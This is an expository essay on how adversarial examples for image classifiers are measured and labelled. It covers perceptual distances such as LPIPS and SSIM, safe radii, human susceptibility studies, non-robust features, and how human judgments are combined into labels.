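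Attacks not designed to fool LPIPS can still distort it. In an undated post, the institute appliedAI reported testing this with perturbations made to fool a VGG network, a common type of image classifier. For comparison, the researchers added each perturbation to other photographs, where it looked much the same but rarely fooled the network. When LPIPS used a VGG network, it gave clearly higher distances for the original attacks than for the same perturbations on other photographs. When it used AlexNet, the difference almost vanished for L∞ attacks, but not for attacks limited by earth mover's distance.

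In the post, appliedAI acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a perturbation may be more visible on a photograph it was not made for. The comparison is still a reason not to rank different attacks by LPIPS alone, and appliedAI concludes that surveys of people remain necessary for now.

SSIM contains no network, but an attack program can aim at it too. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks and learn how much weight to give each. The program minimises

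1.3 · (confidence in the correct label) + (1 − SSIM)

This attack fooled one robust CIFAR-100 network on 99.77% of images, with an average SSIM of 0.94. AdvAD, an earlier attack designed to be hard to see, fooled it on 79.14%, with an average SSIM of 0.83. The newer attack optimises partly for SSIM, so its 0.94 is weaker evidence about what viewers would see than the same score for an attack that ignored SSIM. But the images also improved under LPIPS, which the attack did not optimise.

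Recent figures show how far the two scores can diverge. *RAID* reports both scores for three L∞ budgets. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports both for two versions of one attack. The first version targets a detector's internal encoding of the image, and the second targets the image's pixels.

| Images | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
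|---|---|---|
| *RAID*, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| *RAID*, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| *RAID*, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Attack on the internal code | 0.24 | about 0.96 |
| Attack on the pixels | 0.38 | about 0.96 |

An LPIPS of 0.24 goes with an SSIM of 0.63 in one collection and 0.96 in the other, so an LPIPS threshold copied from one paper to the other would clearly mean something different. The pictures differ, and the calculations may too. Within the second paper, two attacks with equal SSIM have different LPIPS. *RAID* treats a low LPIPS only as evidence of low measured distortion and does not call its perturbations imperceptible.

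Researchers have tried several ways to make these distances harder to fool. One averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the two images, so an attacker has to fool it under all of them at once. Another compares the responses of a robust network, which change less under small perturbations. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its distances predicted people's choices between two distorted images better than earlier robust distances, both with and without an attack, even though the earlier ones had been trained on such choices.

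A third repair comes with a proof. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) describes a distance by Ghazanfari and colleagues that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the responses never move further than the image does:

‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖₂ ≤ ‖a − b‖₂

If an attacker adds a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 to an image, the learned distance between that image and any other can change by at most 0.5. However, this guarantee is stated in L2, the kind of pixel norm that the learned distance was supposed to replace.

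### A distance that matches the labels

All these distances aim to follow what people see. Tramèr and colleagues ask for something else, a distance that follows the labels. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for any image x, any image x₁ with the same label and any image x₂ with a different one,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Their proof that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier has two directions. The first uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored example.

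An aligned distance would be enough to build a classifier that is always right. The classifier stores one correctly labelled image per class, so ten images for CIFAR-10, and gives each new image the label of the closest stored image. If a new image x shows a cat, the stored cat has the same label as x and the other nine stored images have different ones. By the definition of an aligned distance, the stored cat is closest to x, so the classifier labels x "cat". The same reasoning applies to every other class.

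For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect classifier. Let the distance between two images be 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Then any two cat images are at distance 0, and a cat image and a dog image are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

The proof is correct, but the definition of alignment is very demanding. It requires every cat picture to be closer to every other cat picture than to any dog picture. Even a flawless measure of how different two pictures look would fail, because a white cat on a sofa looks more like a white dog on the same sofa than like a black cat in a tree. A distance can therefore fail the alignment test and still be excellent at predicting which differences people notice.

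In fact, no distance that changes gradually can pass the test in any useful way. Return to the chain of images that blends a cat into a dog, in which no value changes by more than one brightness level per step. Let u be the last image that the oracle labels "cat" and w the next one. Let δ be the most that a distance can change when one of the two images moves by one such step. Then:

1. The distance from u to itself is 0, so the distance from u to w is at most δ.
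2. Since w is not a cat, every cat must be closer to u than w is, and so less than δ away from u.
3. Take any two cats, a and b. Alignment requires b to be closer to a than w is. The distance from a to w is at most δ more than the distance from a to u, which is itself less than δ.
4. So any two cats are less than 2δ apart.

If an invisible step can change the distance only slightly, all cats lie very close together, however different they look. If the distance is also continuous, δ can shrink towards zero as the steps get finer, which puts all cats at distance 0 from each other. The distance built from a perfect classifier avoids the contradiction only by jumping from 0 to 1 at the boundary, and it still puts all cats at distance 0.

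### A safe radius for each image

Researchers who copy a label to an altered image don't need anything so strong. They need only a radius r(x) for each original x such that every image within that radius has the same label:

if dist(x, x̂) ≤ r(x), then O(x̂) = O(x)

This requirement does not constrain distant images of cats and dogs, and a continuous distance can satisfy it. The radius must stay below the size of the smallest change that alters the label, so it shrinks towards zero as an image approaches the boundary of its class. An ordinary norm can also work if the radius varies between images.

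Examples from Tramèr and colleagues show how much the safe radius can vary. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was an L2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry was a change of 22, so the safe radius for each picture is smaller than its figure. A photograph in which the object fills the frame would presumably allow a larger radius. They also cite a patterned L∞ change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, that made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet category. On CIFAR-10, some researchers have tried to build defences for changes of 32/255, although others had shown that changes of that size can blend one class into another.

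Setting the radius is the hard part. Sharif and colleagues raise the idea of a separate threshold for each image, but note that without a reliable automatic method, people might have to help set every one. A radius is too large if someone finds a label-changing image within it, but failing to find one is little evidence that the radius is small enough, as the gap between the automatic and handmade digits showed.

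A safe radius also excludes many harmless changes. Sharif's team misled people about many thumbnails with L2 changes of 6, so a safe L2 radius will rarely be large enough to include the turned horse, whose L2 change is 15.83. A better distance would put the turned horse inside the radius and keep the misleading changes out. No useful distance is aligned, so it seems fairer to compare distances by how well they separate harmless changes from misleading ones than to ask which is aligned.

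### Adversarial examples without a distance

The remaining option is to drop the distance and ask only whether people agree on what the altered image shows. Gilmer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues proposed versions of this in 2018. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' summary, the version by Brown and colleagues comes close to the broadest definition of an adversarial example, since it admits any image that people and the model label differently. Researchers call such images unrestricted adversarial examples.

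By this standard, the turned horse counts as an attack if the model classifies it as a truck, regardless of the L2 norm of the change. A photograph with a conspicuous sticker also counts if the model misclassifies it, as long as the main object is still easy to see.

The change need not be invisible either, and often it isn't. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from unrestricted attacks, some of which their inventors had described as imperceptible. People could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones. This refutes the claims of invisibility, but the images still qualify under a definition that depends only on labels.

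Without a limit on the change, however, the attacker's task can become trivial, because any ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies counts as a successful attack. It also no longer makes sense to report robust accuracy at a stated budget or to prove that a model is robust to every permitted change.

Human labels also cost money, and the amount depends on whether researchers collect them after an attack or during it. Sharif's participants labelled 25 images in about six minutes for one dollar. At that rate, having five people check each of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images would take 200 hours and cost about $2,000, before the platform's fees. A laboratory could afford that for a few models. But an attack that takes 10,000 steps on each of 1,000 images, with one person labelling the image at every step, would need ten million labels, which would cost $400,000.

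## Whose judgment settles what an image shows

Tramèr and colleagues counted a redrawn digit as a 5 if enough people who looked at it called it a 5. Every test of this kind assumes that an image shows what people say it shows, so people are counted as right whenever a network disagrees with them. There are four reasons to doubt that they should be, even though the assumption seems obvious for a picture of a cat. The perturbations that fool networks also affect people, people can sometimes guess a network's strange answers, networks may respond to real patterns that people can't see, and people disagree among themselves.

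### People are swayed too

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered ImageNet photographs to 38 people. The photographs came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. An attack program altered each picture so that ten networks would classify it as the other category in its pair. To bring the networks slightly closer to human vision, the researchers blurred their input increasingly towards the edges, as the eye does. The L∞ limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and viewers could see the change.

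Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds before a burst of random black-and-white patterns interrupted further processing. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. A flipped perturbation contains as much noise, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

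People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. But this may have been only because the noise hid something important, such as the cat's ears. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither answer was right. For example, a viewer might see an airplane, altered towards "dog" with a budget of 40/255, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three pairs of categories, people chose the attacker's target more often than the 50% expected by chance.

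In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and showed participants two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit. Both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. In other trials they had to say which looked more like a truck, so preferring the cleaner image would not have produced the predicted answers to both questions.

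The table gives the size of the effects. The participant counts in the first row match those of the 2018 study for each pair of categories, so the row probably uses the same data. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | L∞ budget | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, two options | 32/255 | 63–71 ms | 4–9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
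| Name the object, cat or dog | 32/255 | Unlimited | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with a flipped perturbation |
| Pick the more cat-like of two cat pictures, and similar | 2/255 to 16/255 | Unlimited | 3–5 points above chance |
| Pick the more cat-like of two omelettes, and similar | 2/255 to 16/255 | Unlimited | 5–7 points above chance |

In the omelette task, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at an alteration limit of 2/255, while a network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. The effect on people is real, since about 390 took part, but it is much smaller than the effect on the network.

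Veerabadran and colleagues also showed people single altered images and asked what they were. Participants still named the original object with relatively few errors, even at 16/255. Someone can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another without mistaking either for a cat. These results therefore do little to weaken the premise if it refers to what people say an image shows when they have time to look.

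Elsayed and colleagues point out that if the correct label for an image is whatever people say it is, no image can ever fool a person. A picture of a spider that someone takes for a snake in a 63-millisecond flash would be a picture of a snake. They compare this with asking whether a number is prime, where the correct answer does not depend on what people guess. For pictures, they use the label that people gave the unaltered image, and assume that their perturbations are too small to change it.

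We can settle the spider case by trusting a long look over a glance. But if an alteration changes what people see however long they look, either the picture now shows something else, or everyone is wrong about it and the only proof is the picture's history. Elsayed and colleagues accept that anyone who tries to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of true labels than people's judgment of the pictures.

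### Guessing the machine's answer

The premise matters most when people and networks disagree. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) argue that people and networks disagree less than it seems. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns generated to get a confident label from a network, rather than altered photographs. One was an orange-yellow blob that the network labelled "bagel".

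Participants saw 48 such images and guessed which of two labels a machine had given each one. The wrong label came from another of the images. They guessed correctly 74% of the time. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of the participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, and when the question was simply "What is this?", 90% did.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that these high percentages came from the counting method. Zhou and Firestone counted a participant as agreeing with the machine if she matched its label on two or more of the 48 images, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. With 48 labels to choose from, someone guessing at random matches the machine on one image on average, with a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly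 one. This rule would therefore count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the machine.

The average participant matched the machine on about five of 48 images. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of the images.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
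| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of coloured static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, original digit not allowed | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

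People agreed with the machine more often than chance, but this depended heavily on the images. The one labelled "chainlink fence" is easy to match to its label because it looks like a chainlink fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues then compared a good and a bad example from each of ten categories, both made by the same method. With four options, agreement was well above the chance level of 25% for the good examples and significantly below it for the bad ones.

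The answer options mattered just as much. One image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. A participant choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can get the answer from the colour alone. In a test with ten images, people given random alternatives agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues gave other people alternatives that shared each image's visible features, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The people given random alternatives had apparently used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels, without recognising a volcano.

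Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, a distinction that supports the premise. A network has to pick a label in either case. Their participants also had to pick one, even when asked "What is this?", because they could not answer "nothing on this list". The problem is clearest with the altered digits, where the researchers told people not to give the digit they saw first. A study of what people think an image shows has to let them reject every label, as Tramèr and colleagues do with their "garbage class".

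Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even when choosing between only two options. They suggest that this may be weak evidence about how people recognise animals. A network receives the pixel values directly, while people depend on a screen and their eyes, and the perturbation is often too small to change any pixel on the screen. On this view, people might give the same answer as the network if they could see what it receives.

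### Patterns that people cannot see

A perturbation that looks like static may contain information about the category that the network names. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They took each CIFAR-10 training image and picked a new label for it at random.
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it the new label. A dog might now have the label "cat" but still look like the same dog.
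3. They trained a new network on the altered images and new labels only.
4. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered images with their usual labels.

A person would learn nothing useful from this training set, because the visible objects are unrelated to the labels. The new network still classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

In a harder version, all images of one category received the same new label, so that every dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". The visible content of the training images was then misleading, because a network that learned to call dog-shaped things cats would get every dog in the test wrong. The network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of the category they were aimed at.

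Ilyas and colleagues call this something a useful but non-robust feature. To define it, they use two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that turns an image x into a number. They scale f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the class after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation v for each image:

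E[min over v of y · f(x + v)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose f is +1 for 80% of cats and −1 for 80% of dogs, with y = +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so f is useful. If an invisible change can always reverse f, an attacker can lower the average to −1. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using f, because it improves accuracy on unaltered images.

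They also did the reverse, training a network on a dataset they had made to keep mainly the features used by a robust model. The network was fairly robust without any adversarial training, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data.

Some adversarial perturbations do not work like this. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and that a new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal images. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random labels could come from robust features that the attack had slightly changed. This does not explain the 43.7%, because in that version the robust features point to the wrong label.

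Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because the features a network relies on look illegitimate only by people's idea of similarity. In training, a pattern that predicts cats is as useful as a tail, even if people can't see it. If the pattern does predict cats, it is fair to ask why people should overrule a network that uses it.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks it is too early to decide whether such patterns are real features of the world. Researchers tend to divide what a network learns into signal and noise, but he adds artefacts as a third possibility. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to predict where the sun was, but its shape comes partly from the lens, and its bright discs were not in the sky. The way a network processes images might produce similar patterns, which would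 be useful for prediction without being features of the objects shown.

A pattern that people can't see is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to them and matter a great deal in a mating display. Buckner also points out that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose. A film director, for example, may add lens flares deliberately.

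He suggests looking for the cause of each kind of pattern, checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether one can use it to control the thing it predicts. His example of a pattern that fails the last test is the jagged shapes he saw during visual migraines. In Germany, he had these migraines only when cycling through one forest in bright sun, so the shapes perfectly predicted where he was, but treating the migraine would not have changed his location.

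A pattern can predict a category without making a picture show that category. Elsayed and colleagues left out photographs with large lawns because almost all of them showed dogs. A visible lawn is therefore good evidence of a dog, but painting one behind a cat does not make the cat a dog. The same should hold for a pattern that people can't see. In ordinary photographs, the pattern may be present because a cat was, but the attacker adds it to a picture without a cat.

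An invisible pattern can be evidence of what was in front of the camera. If people mistake a cat for a dog in a blurred but unaltered photograph, a network that picks up such a pattern may classify it correctly. The same could be true of a medical scan whose label comes from a biopsy. But for categories that people assign by looking, such a pattern is no reason to prefer the network's label to the judgment of viewers who can clearly see a dog.

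### Coloured noise that a network calls a cat

If a pattern that predicts cats were enough to make something a picture of a cat, a great deal of meaningless noise would qualify. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much. For each category c, they consider the set of all images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence:

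{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

To sample the set of images that a network labels "cat", a program changes random coloured noise step by step until the network gives that label a probability of 90%. With an ordinary network, the results still look like noise to people.

The researchers then estimated in how many independent directions the sampled images vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, one measure is the participation ratio:

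d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. Shirian and colleagues' effective number of changed values has the same form.

| Images in one category | Largest possible d | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepts | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Images that the most robust CIFAR-10 networks accept | 3,072 | about 250 |
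| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Images that an ordinary ImageNet network accepts | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

Volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, so the number of images differs far more than d does. As a rough illustration, if an image could take two positions in each direction, 10 directions would allow 1,024 images and 3,060 would allow about 10⁹²¹. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, accepted as wide a range of images for a caption of random keystrokes as for "a photo of a bedroom".

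Salvatore and colleagues think adversarial examples arise because a network's set of "cats" fills nearly the whole space of images, so every picture of a dog must be close to it. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, the squared L2 distance from a random image falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. That is still an L2 distance of about 7, well above the usual limit of 0.5 for an attack, so the model reproduces the trend but does not account for ordinary attacks.

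Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images. With the most robust networks, the program even turned noise into something people could recognise for a few categories, such as horses and deer.

The figures of 10 and 20 come from photographs in data sets, not from asking people which images they would accept, so the comparison with people is indirect. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with some noise, which can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the true human figure must be higher. A large gap would probably remain, because the participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which images vary only slightly.

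The sampling method also tends to raise the figure for networks. The starting noise already varies in every direction, so if a small change makes the network confident, the finished images will vary in nearly every direction too. But the network still has a real weakness, because a small change to almost any noise makes it confident. A network this confident about noise can't replace people as the judge of what altered images show.

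### Which people, and under what conditions

People also disagree with one another, and the same person may give different answers on different occasions. Answers can depend on viewing time, as with the briefly shown pictures. They can also depend on image size, because the images of coloured static that Zhou and Firestone used contain a small, often central "object" that is visible only on very close inspection. Practice also has an effect, since participants who matched labels to those images improved over just eight trials.

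Expertise matters when the categories are narrow. ImageNet has a category for Chesapeake Bay retrievers, which most people could not tell from similar dogs. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by merging such categories into broad ones like "dog". A researcher who keeps the narrow label has to decide whether ordinary viewers or people who know about dogs should judge the images.

It is more reasonable to conclude that a human label, like indistinguishability, needs stated conditions than that no such label exists. The researcher has to say who looked at the image, for how long, at what size, and which answers they could choose from. The choice of conditions need not be arbitrary, because some give people more information than others. A long look at a suitably enlarged picture usually reveals more than a glance at a thumbnail. But the intended use can justify a different choice, such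 as a short look from a distance to test whether drivers will misread an altered road sign.

### From answers to a label

Even when conditions are fixed, someone has to combine several people's answers into one label. In this invented example, ten people look at three altered versions of a handwritten 3.

| Answers from ten people | Most votes | At least 70% agreement | Label copied from the original |
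|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 3, one says 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Six say 8, four say 3 | 8 | No label | 3 |
| Four say 8, three say 3, three cannot tell | 8 | No label | 3 |

Taking the most popular answer is simple and nearly always produces a label, but it hides disagreement. It labels the third image an 8 although most people did not call it one. Requiring more than half the votes would leave the third image unlabelled but still label the second an 8.

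An agreement threshold, such as the 70% that Tramèr and colleagues used, leaves doubtful images without a label, but the result can still depend on who is on the panel. If 60% of all possible viewers would call an image an 8, a panel of ten has a 38% chance of reaching 70% agreement on that answer, while a panel of 100 has only about a 2.5% chance. A higher threshold makes labels more reliable but leaves out more images, and those are likely to be the ones an attacker has changed most successfully. Researchers should therefore report how many images had no label.

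Expert labels are better when most people lack the knowledge to answer. If nine out of ten viewers call a dhole a fox, a larger panel will only make the wrong answer look more certain. But experts are expensive and can also disagree, and they offer little advantage in telling a cat from a truck.

The recorded origin of a photograph can settle what was in front of the camera when even experts cannot tell from the picture. A photographer may know that a blurred shape was a cat, and a zoo's records may identify an animal as a dhole. But the record does not change when an attacker alters the file, so it cannot establish whether the altered picture still shows the animal. Copying the original picture's label to the altered one has the same limitation, even if people chose that label by looking at the original.

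These methods work better in combination. Researchers can use records or experts to label the original, then give a panel plenty of time to say what the altered version shows, with "none of these" as an option. A second panel should label the unaltered version under the same conditions. If 96% of the second panel and 94% of the first give the original label, the alteration has probably made little difference. If the first panel's figure is instead 60%, the label copied from the original is doubtful, even though most people still give it.

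This does not work for images generated from scratch, because there is no original to compare them with. Buckner notes that there is usually no fact about what such images "really" depict. The panel's answers are then the only basis for labelling them, and if people see only coloured noise, the appropriate label is "none of these".
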